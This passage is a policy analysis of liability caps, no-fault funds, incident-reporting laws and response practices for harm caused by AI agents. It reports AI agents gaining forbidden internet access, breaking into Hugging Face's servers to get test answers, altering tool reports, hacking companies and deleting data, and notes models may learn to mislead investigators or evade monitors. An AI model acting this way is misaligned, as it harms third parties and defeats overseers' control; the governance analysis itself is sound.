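Victims of a serious accident have to prove that it caused their losses, but generally not that anyone was careless. Collecting the full second layer would take nearly seven years, because each owner owes no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. The second layer has never been needed. Claims from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came to about $71 million, which the first layer covered.

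Critics consider the cap a subsidy, since the nuclear industry pays nothing for protection against larger claims. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Such estimates depend on the probability of accidents so rare that there is little evidence about them. A cap on AI liability would lead to the same disagreement, with even less data to resolve it.

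Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability regime for developers of the most advanced models. It would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a cap well above the developer's wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might lead them to scale back their activity.

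In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) would use a liability cap differently, to reward developers who obtain a federal safety certificate. They do not propose an industry pool. The cap gives developers a reason to accept inspection voluntarily, but it also weakens their incentive to be careful.

The two proposals have different effects because developers differ in wealth. In the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of $10 billion of harm, suppose the law caps liability at $5 billion and requires insurance for that amount. The $1 billion firm's expected cost would rise from $1 million to $5 million a year. A developer worth $100 billion could have paid the full $10 billion, so its expected cost would fall from $10 million to $5 million. For the richest companies, a certificate would therefore need to improve safety at least as much as the cap reduced it. Trout's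 cap avoids this problem only if it exceeds what the richest developer could pay.

Pooling also gives members a reason to watch one another. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants. It once helped get a utility's top executives dismissed by telling the company's board about warnings the executives had ignored. An AI pool would have far fewer members. If six developers had to raise $15.8 billion, each would owe about $2.6 billion. Investors might also abandon all six after a catastrophe, just when the pool needed the money, whereas electricity companies would still have customers. An AI pool should therefore collect at least part of its money in advance.

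### The state as insurer of last resort

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. Under a 2002 law, they must offer terrorism cover and the federal government reinsures them. The government pays only if certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $500 million in premiums and $1 billion in claims would pay $280 million and the government $720 million.

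A government backstop for AI, like the one for terrorism insurance, could persuade insurers to cover flaws in shared models, which they now tend to exclude. The main objection is that taxpayers would bear the worst losses without charging for that risk beforehand. The terrorism programme can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on insurance policies, but that spreads the cost over all policyholders instead of charging those who created the danger.

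Trout replies, in his paper on uninsurable risks, that the government already bears this risk because it could not credibly refuse to help after a major disaster. He would therefore charge developers a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size, and the government would cover the resulting liability. The fee would depend on the danger, unlike the old fees for nuclear indemnity, which rose with a plant's power output and so gave its owner no reason to run it more safely.

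Officials would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and rewarding answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. For example, if 40% of experts said the yearly chance of a particular disaster was above 1%, but respondents had predicted that only 20% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to. A developer would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its own fee.

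The fees would also help pay for safety research, with the largest subsidies going to projects that many developers supported. If ten developers each gave $10,000 to a project, the formula would bring its total to $1 million, but if one developer gave the whole $100,000, the project would receive no subsidy.

This is the most complete of the proposals for deterring very large harms, but it depends heavily on the expert survey. The survey rewards honest answers, but the experts could still be wrong because they have never seen the disasters they would be estimating. Trout acknowledges that both the survey and the funding method need more testing. The scheme also would not cover a model trained abroad or just below the size threshold.

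### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund compensates people for a particular kind of harm regardless of who was to blame. One example is the US vaccine injury programme, which is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if the injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time. Haykel reports that the programme has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s.

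The US oil spill fund works differently because the polluter remains liable. The fund can pay for damage if the responsible company can't or won't pay, or if nobody knows where the oil came from, and then tries to recover the money. Taxes on oil have provided most of its income.

For AI agents, Haykel suggests a published schedule of payments for each kind of harm. He would start with pilot schemes in narrow areas, such as unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount by financial agents. He identifies three difficulties: nobody has enough data to set the levy accurately, firms with safe agents would leave a voluntary scheme to avoid subsidising the others, and firms might take less care if the fund paid for their mistakes. The oil fund addresses the last problem by recovering the money from the responsible party, which works only when that party is known and solvent.

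Proving that an agent was involved is also harder than proving that someone received a vaccine, which a clinic records. A deleted database may look the same whether an agent, a criminal or a careless employee deleted it. If the fund paid only for harms caused by agents, victims of ordinary hacks would have a reason to blame an agent. The fund would therefore need investigators and rules about evidence, which would make it slower and more expensive than its supporters might hope.

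### The insurer that pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays first, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. A cyclist with £20,000 of injuries could collect from the insurer while the insurer and the carmaker argued for years about the software. A carmaker at fault would eventually bear the cost, so it would still have a reason to build safer cars.

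This is the best of these arrangements for a victim with a small claim, because the insurer has the money and expertise to pursue a manufacturer. But it works only if there is an insurance policy. Britain compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers separately, through the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Insurers fund the bureau through a levy, which motorists ultimately pay for in their premiums. The bureau restricts claims for property damage when nobody can identify the vehicle, partly because such claims are easy to invent.

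Insurance requirements would be harder to enforce for AI agents than for cars. Cars have number plates, and the police can seize an uninsured one, but a website usually can't tell whether an agent visiting it is insured. Cloud companies could require proof of insurance before hosting an agent, though this would miss agents that people run on their own computers.

### Stakes and automatic payouts

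Two proposals from 2026 would require the company that provides an agent to deposit money before the agent starts work. A smart contract, a program that runs on a shared public ledger, would hold the deposit and pay customers according to rules fixed in advance.

Under the scheme in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), an agent's operator must specify how it will repair a mistake and how much it will pay for whatever it can't repair. Suppose an operator promises a shop $5 for each lost customer record and $100 for each hour of disruption, up to $5,000. Its agent wrongly deletes 10,000 records, and the system restores 9,900 of them in two hours. The shop would receive $500 for the 100 missing records and $200 for the disruption.

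In simulated database failures, this system reduced uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. The result was the same when an ordinary company held the deposit under the same payment rules. The smart contract therefore matters only if the parties don't trust anyone to hold the money.

Hua and colleagues propose a scheme that doesn't require a repair plan. A provider makes a promise, such as never letting its agent delete anything without permission. A customer who suspects a breach posts a small bond, and an independent verifier checks the agent's records. If the provider doesn't produce the records within three days, the customer wins, so the provider has a strong reason to keep good records.

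The system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after changes to what the agents recorded. It wrongly reported a violation in about 7% of runs without violations. Detection rates ranged from over 90% when outsiders had manipulated the agent to below 20% on customer-service tasks before the changes. These results are good enough for simple promises about payments or deletions, but not for promises of general good behaviour.

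Deposits can also run out. In one example, the provider deposits 1 ether, a digital currency, and pays 0.1 ether per breach, so the deposit covers ten claims. A dishonest provider could trigger breaches in its own sessions and pay the deposit back to itself before real customers could claim it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on outsiders to challenge false claims. A challenger risks a bond and has to pay to investigate, so challenging is worthwhile only if the probability that the claim is false exceeds

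(γ + c/b) / (1 + γ)

where b is the claimant's bond, c is the cost of checking, and γ is the challenger's bond divided by the claimant's. With two $100 bonds and a $10 check, the challenger needs to be 55% sure. With two $12 bonds, the figure is 92%, so most small false claims would probably go unchallenged.

Both systems mainly serve the provider's customers. Hua and colleagues allow claims only from a registered party to the session, which would exclude the PocketOS traveller.

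### Two hundred firms and an operator nobody can find

Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model, builds an agent on it and runs it anonymously. The agent breaks into the systems of 200 small firms and wipes their records, and nobody can trace the operator. Each firm spends $30,000 rebuilding its records, for a total of $6 million.

| Scheme | Who would pay | What the firms must prove | Would they receive money? |
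|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | A defendant that loses in court | A valid claim and, under current US law, malice or recklessness | Probably not, unless the model's developer is liable |
| Trout's capped developer liability | The developer's insurer | That the model caused the loss and the event was a critical occurrence | Only if the event could easily have been catastrophic |
| State reinsurance | Each firm's own insurer, with state help for very large losses | That its policy covers the loss | Only firms with suitable insurance |
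| No-fault fund | A levy on AI companies | That an agent caused the loss, and its cost | Yes, if the fund covers lost business data |
| Insurer pays first | The operator's insurer | That the insured agent caused the loss | No, unless an industry body covers untraced agents |
| Provider's stake | The agent's provider | A broken promise in a recorded session | No, because the firms have no session with the agent |

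Only the no-fault fund and a body like the Motor Insurers' Bureau could reliably pay these firms. Both spread the cost over identifiable companies, so careful businesses would pay for harm caused by someone unidentified. Motorists already accept this arrangement, and here the cost would be modest. A levy of 0.1% on $10 billion of AI sales would raise $10 million, enough to pay all 200 firms in full. A $5,000 deductible would reduce the bill to $5 million and discourage trivial or invented claims.

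The fund should keep the right to recover its money from the operator if anyone later identifies them. It could also investigate once for all 200 firms, which would be much cheaper than 200 separate attempts to prove that an agent was responsible. But the fund would give the anonymous operator no reason to take care, and it would do little to influence the model's developer unless the levy depended on how dangerous each model was.

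The right design depends on why the responsible party would fail to compensate victims. A no-fault fund with a right of recovery suits moderate losses when the responsible party cannot be found. For disasters that would cost more than a known developer could pay, a risk-based fee or compulsory insurance collected beforehand is better, because it changes the developer's incentives while the harm can still be prevented. Stakes are useful for customers, who can check the promise and the deposit before hiring an agent.

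Money would also arrive too late for some of the 200 firms. A repair shop with enough cash for one month could close while the fund was checking its claim, so the fund would need to make early partial payments. If a firm had no backup, $30,000 might pay for a new database but not restore ten years of customer histories. If the agent had copied medical or legal files before wiping them, no payment could undo the copying, and the same is true of Hugging Face's data. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation from their scheme for similar reasons. Trout adds that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or to claim.

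## Reporting: which incidents must be disclosed, to whom and how fast

A fund that pays the victims of untraced agents needs to know that an agent was involved, and often only the company that ran the agent knows. So far companies have mostly decided for themselves when to disclose this, and a reporting duty takes that choice away from them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach before it told the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google told the public that Gemini had hacked three companies only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

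### The parts of a reporting duty

A doctor who diagnoses measles must usually notify the local health department, often within 24 hours, and the department keeps the patient's name private. Any reporting duty has to settle who reports, what event triggers the duty, who receives the report, how soon it must arrive, and who else may see it. A weakness in one of these parts can make the others useless. For example, a 24-hour deadline achieves little if the trigger is so narrow that nobody has to report.

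A deadline also depends on when the clock starts. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If a law had required disclosure within 72 hours of discovery, Anthropic could have warned the police 75 days after the tip and still complied. Such a rule gives companies that monitor their agents badly more time than those that monitor them well. A law on agents could avoid this by following US health-privacy rules, which start the clock when an organisation would have discovered a breach of patient data with reasonable diligence.

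Reporting differs from information sharing, the continuing exchange of warnings among developers, researchers and governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes reporting as a one-way notice to an authority after a qualifying event. It also warns officials that a deadline can be too short for thorough analysis, and that a badly designed information exchange can trigger a reporting duty by accident. The concern about deadlines is fair, because finding out why an agent misbehaved can take weeks. But OpenAI used its unfinished internal investigation as a reason to keep Australia waiting, and later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

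Staged reporting solves most of this problem. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer files a short initial report within days, updates it at least every four weeks, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Four regimes

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both with a 72-hour reporting deadline, take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires reporting and the code of practice gives the details. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The US federal arrangement dates from October 2026 and centres on the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI.

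| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code | US federal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI developers |
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Essentially the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Any incident involving their models; the agencies' practices add near misses |
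| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | EU AI Office | NIST, NSA and CISA, while officials design a single process |
| By when | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | "Immediately", with no fixed number of hours |
| Who sees it | Officials; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary | State officials | Officials with a duty of confidentiality | Not settled |
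| Legal force | Binding | Binding from 2027 | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary | No statute |

Federal reporting rules are the least settled. In September, the administration's plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how quickly that changed. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the reporting process, according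 to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, including channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

The Super Intelligence Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out, so the threat depends on whatever other laws an agency could use against a company that doesn't report. In mid-November Michael was still working on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December the White House and the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord agreed on dates for hiring external auditors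 and setting minimum internal controls, but the commitments in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include no date for incident reporting.

### Why California and the EU treated the breach differently

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, while California officials said the breach did not meet their state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

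Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. Catastrophic harm means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. If Hugging Face's repairs had cost $1 million, the loss would have been a thousandth of that threshold. The closest match is the clause covering a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Investigators did find agents altering what their tools reported. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and officials could reasonably conclude that a breach to obtain test answers did not.

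New York would probably reach the same result. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed was broader, because it covered a model that acted without a user's request if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature then moved the text closer to California's. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold these states share.

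The EU's definition is wider but vaguer. The breach at Hugging Face killed or injured no one, and the company ran no obvious critical infrastructure, so a report would be compulsory only if the damage to its servers counted as serious harm to property or if a cybersecurity breach counted by itself. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The Act also might not cover the model mainly responsible for the breach, because it was an unreleased research model and the recitals exclude some models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes.

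A company in OpenAI's position has good reason to notify even if the law may not require it. A notice costs little, while the maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's notification is therefore weak evidence that the law required it. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

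The breach would now clearly count as a control incident under the federal arrangement, even if nobody outside the company had been harmed. Reporting it under the agencies' practices would still be voluntary.

None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI tell Hugging Face any sooner. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face the next day. The RAISE Act's 72 hours would have run until 23 July, the code's five days for a cybersecurity breach until 25 July, and California's 15 days until 4 August. The required reports also go to officials, so a developer could comply with SB 53 without ever telling the company its agents had attacked. Data breach laws often require notice to the people affected, but they mostly cover personal data, which few of the 2026 attacks exposed.

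### GovAI's proposals and what they would cost

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would have applied before the breach. They would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. Under a 15-day deadline, officials would have heard about it by mid-June, about a month before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. They could have asked how the agent got online and whether the next test would be different. They might also have done nothing, as OpenAI did with some of its own warnings.

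The main drawback of near-miss reporting is the number of reports. Suppose a developer runs a million test sessions a year and one in a thousand produces a near miss. If an official spends ten hours on each report, that company's reports would keep about six people busy full time, and serious reports would be mixed in with trivial ones. Officials could ask for prompt reports only when an agent gets outside its test environment, and for quarterly totals of other near misses.

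Developers run internal tests to provoke failures, and a developer that must report every failure might test less aggressively or stop looking. Requiring developers to report promptly only when an agent escapes would remove most of this problem. It would also protect trade secrets, because companies would rarely have to describe how an unreleased model behaves in internal tests.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that the limited scope of this voluntary work left important questions unanswered. Compulsory investigations would require access to unreleased models and confidential records, as well as skills that few people have. A developer might also have to suspend work during an investigation. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond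 Frontier Models* that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. An investigator who interviews the model about its conduct may therefore learn very little.

That makes records more important, and GovAI would specify which data developers must keep, since ordinary security logs can expire before a victim hears of a breach. Requiring developers to keep the full records of hacking tests for a year would cost little compared with the tests themselves. The same rule would be harder to justify for ordinary customers' sessions, because those logs contain private messages and business documents that thieves could steal for as long as the company kept them. A sensible rule would require developers to keep customers' logs for longer only where monitoring had flagged something.

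Another recommendation is to attribute agents more reliably, for example through identifiers like the proposed "dog tags". This would burden people with honest reasons to stay anonymous and the companies that must build and check the identifiers. It would also fail to identify anyone who runs a freely available model and removes its identifier.

GovAI would make developers plan how to fix each failure, have officials check the fixes, and share the lessons across the industry. Companies will object that describing a failure can help competitors or, worse, show attackers a weakness that others haven't yet fixed. Officials could delay publishing the technical details until developers have had time to act. Sharing has a documented benefit, since OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records and discover three breaches. The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely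 in this way.

### Whether to protect companies that report

GovAI's remaining recommendation is to pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies want them because a useful report contains the facts a victim's lawyer or a prosecutor needs: what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

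A developer can have a strong financial incentive not to report an incident. Suppose its agent does $6 million of damage to a business that does not know who attacked it. If the developer reports the incident, it must pay the $6 million and a $4 million regulatory fine. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody will trace the attack anyway, in which case it owes the same $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. With a $1 million penalty, silence costs an average of $2.2 million (20% of $11 million), compared with $10 million for reporting, so a developer that cared only about money would not report.

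| Protection for a company that reports | Cost of reporting | Concealment penalty needed to make silence dearer | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Over $40 million | $6 million |
| No regulatory fine | $6 million | Over $20 million | $6 million |
| No fine and no damages | Nothing | None | Nothing |

Waiving the fine for companies that report halves the concealment penalty lawmakers would need, and the victim still receives full compensation. Complete immunity would produce more reports but leave the victim uncompensated. A higher chance of discovery would reduce the required penalty even more. If outsiders would trace half of all attacks and the law waived the fine, a concealment penalty of just over $2 million would be enough.

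Critics of safe harbours point out that fines deter carelessness, and that in the example a careless developer that reports pays $6 million instead of $10 million. Regulators also use the threat of a fine to make companies change their practices, and would lose that leverage over any company that had reported. A company might report everything it could think of to protect itself. These objections justify limits on the protection, such as excluding companies that acted recklessly, ignored an earlier warning or waited to report until a journalist called.

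Whether legal protection for developers hurts victims also depends on what developers must do to get it. Most victims of a hidden attack can't bring a claim because they don't know whom to sue. If the law protected only developers that had reported the attack to the victim as well as the authorities, some victims would be better off than they are now, even if the report could not be used in court.

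Aviation has the longest experience with this bargain. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, and in 1976 handed it to NASA because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could punish them.

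NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages. Victims' families can still sue and use factual evidence about the crash.

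This supports a narrower safe harbour than AI companies might like. Aviation rules protect candid reports of near misses and the official analysis of accidents, but victims can still bring claims. By that standard, OpenAI would have had protection for reporting the internet access in May but not for the breach in July. The comparison is imperfect because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an anonymous report conceals its author, whereas an anonymous account of a frontier model's escape could have come from only a handful of companies. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes, while a developer's report may describe its managers' decision to save money on monitoring.

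The new federal arrangement has no equivalent to the separation between NASA, which collects aviation safety reports, and the FAA, which enforces the rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, and his agency is investigating the AI companies. In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement on AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A company's lawyers would have to assume that anything they sent to the White House might reach a prosecutor.

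### The November recommendation

At its meeting on 12 November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It reasoned that advances in AI may have made existing cybersecurity standards out of date. It also asked for clearer and less repetitive reporting rules, and for more protection of critical infrastructure operators against punitive action by regulators. The fullest account of the meeting is Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

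Accounts differ on whom the recommendation would protect. In Newsroom America's account, it would protect companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, and Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise refers to companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. According to Bloomberg, as relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the limits on liability are meant to persuade AI companies to report incidents, and agencies could extend the limits beyond 12 months. In the Hugging Face case, the recommendation would protect Hugging Face under the first account and OpenAI under the second.

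Most of the accounts support the first reading, which has a sensible purpose. A hospital whose patient records an agent has copied may stay silent for fear of a fine for weak security, and that could leave other hospitals exposed. But victims' reports can reveal only part of what happened. Hugging Face reported promptly and still could not say whose agents had attacked it. On this reading, the recommendation would do little to encourage reports from developers, who have the rest of the evidence.

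On either reading, the recommendation advises federal agencies on their own enforcement. It doesn't stop a victim from suing or a state from bringing a case, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue. This answers much of the objection about victims, but it also limits how much candour the recommendation can encourage, since a developer may fear damages more than a regulator's fine. Twelve months is also short, because a company that reports in the eleventh month has no assurance about how an agency will use the report two months later.

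The protection in the federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is also uncertain. The act shields companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses it came from. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the act has repeatedly lapsed, and CNA reported in November that it would expire again in December. Even when in force, it covers only the sharing, so a developer that passed on details of its own agents' attack would remain liable for the attack.

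### Reports from beyond the largest developers

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and New York's RAISE Act also focuses on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang, who wrote their memo in response to the RAISE Act, argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it runs and which tools it can use. They point out that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see what copies of it are doing, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

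SB 53 would not have required Anthropic, Cursor or Railway to report the PocketOS deletion, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The public learned of it because PocketOS's founder wrote about it. If only developers must report incidents, officials will hear mostly about laboratory tests and little about failures at ordinary businesses, where other people's records and money are at stake.

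Lawmakers could require reports from companies that sell or host agents when an agent destroys a customer's data or enters a third party's system without permission, and let everyone else report voluntarily. A duty on every business that uses an agent would be excessive, since a café should not have to file a form when its agent orders too much milk. SB 53 already directs California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, though only about critical safety incidents.

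An office that received reports from both developers and victims could also match them. Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. An official with Hugging Face's evidence could have asked each large developer to check its logs for the dates of the intrusion. This would work only if victims reported incidents, and many small businesses have little time and no lawyer. Matias and Zhang therefore want the state to make reporting easy, and to set common standards for what a report contains and for declaring conflicts of interest.

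## Response: who does what once an agent is causing harm

Even if an official matched a victim's report with a developer's logs on the first day, somebody would still have to stop the agent. Incident response is the organised work of detecting a problem, stopping it, repairing the damage and telling the people who need to know. NIST's standard advice treats this as a job for the whole organisation, not only its security staff, but mostly concerns attacks on computers. According to an abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, planned to tell a workshop in May 2026 that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. He added that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. Those plans come under more strain when the agent is causing the damage.

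### The ten practices

Each of the five stages in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) requires someone to make a decision with whatever evidence is available.

| Stage | Practices | Main decision | Who makes it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Whether to start a training run, test or deployment | Senior managers | A risk assessment |
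| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Whether unusual activity is an incident | The engineer on duty | Logs the agent cannot alter |
| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence; 6. Shutting down the activity | What to stop and what to leave running | The head of the response team, or an automatic rule | Records of this agent and similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Whether to restart | Senior managers | Proof that the new controls work |
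| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Whom to tell, and how much | Managers and lawyers | A timeline and transcripts |

The agencies want an organisation's leadership to approve both the start and the restart. The other entries in the fourth column show the usual arrangement in a large company. A company needs no outside permission to stop its own agent, but an engineer who sees something odd at 3 a.m. may hesitate to halt a test that has cost millions. The agencies therefore advise companies to write down in advance which response follows which event, and to automate those responses where they can. They also ask each company to score the severity of incidents, but leave a common scale to future work, so two companies could rate the same event differently.

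Once an agent has done harm, the agencies want the company to keep the model's weights, its logs and even records of the actions its controls blocked. According to The National Law Review, people should verify the key facts, and the company should cross-check them with models from a different family. A model related to the one under investigation might share its faults. Participants in the May workshop pointed out that keeping everything can conflict with privacy, MeriTalk reported. Lawyers have to reconcile keeping these records with rules that require companies to delete data, and should preferably do so before an incident.

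Lawyers face a second conflict, over who sees the results of an investigation. The agencies ask companies to share timelines and transcripts with the people they harmed, but do not discuss legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer's investigation out of court. The National Law Review recommends having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. A company that did this might refuse to share its findings, because giving a privileged document to an outsider can end the protection. The victim needs the facts within hours, so a sensible company would keep the log of what the agent did separate from its lawyers' analysis of fault.

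OpenAI's experience in July shows the risk of restarting after an incident. Its agents broke into Hugging Face only days after the company had repaired the server they knocked out and resumed the tests. The agencies advise companies to check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and to record the risk that remains. A replay would have tested OpenAI's repair, though it might not have revealed the separate weakness in the software proxy. When an incident happens during training, the company must also recover without teaching the model to hide. A model penalised whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor.

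The notification practice covers companies whose systems an agent only passed through. In the July breach, that would have included the Modal customer whose application the agents used as a base.

All ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. The National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which would bring them into negligence cases. That seems likely for a frontier developer, part of the practices' main audience, but less likely for a bakery that uses an agent to answer email.

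The victims are outside the intended audience. Parnes notes that none of the organisations the agents reached in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also criticises the agencies for listing four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but omitting identity, meaning the accounts and credentials through which an agent acts. This omission matters most for victims, because the system that received the login keeps a log, which is evidence the agent did not write. The criticism is weaker against the practices as a whole, which do tell companies to limit agents' access and revoke credentials after an incident.

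SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, offers a self-assessment that fits victims better. One question is whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. Another is what the company would do if its AI provider refused to process evidence from the attack, for example because the model's safeguards blocked the attacker's files.

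### What the workshop participants found

On 2 November 2026 NIST published an account of the May workshop, which drew more than 400 people from government, industry and elsewhere (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The findings are the participants' judgements rather than experimental results, but three of them can be checked against known cases or simple arithmetic.

Isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because the agent can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose a bookkeeping agent starts sending wrong payments. Unplugging the bookkeeper's computer won't stop the payments if the agent runs in the cloud and holds logins for the company's bank, email and file storage. The responder has to list everything the agent is allowed to do and find the person who can withdraw each permission, including someone at the bank.

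Participants also warned that an incident may be hard to reproduce, since an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 200, an investigator who repeats the task 50 times has only a 22% chance of seeing it happen again. About 600 repetitions would raise the chance to 95%. This weakens a method that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggested for proving causation, in which experts rerun the system with different safeguards. The original records matter more because a few harmless reruns are weak evidence.

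Those records often belong to model developers, resellers, cloud companies or other vendors, which may also control the documentation and the means of repair. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents, promises to preserve evidence and agreed channels of communication. A hospital that bought an agent through a reseller may have no contract with the developer, and would have to ask for the logs as a favour. These terms would help large buyers most, because a company the size of PocketOS can seldom negotiate a developer's standard terms. Small customers would benefit only if developers made the same promises to everyone.

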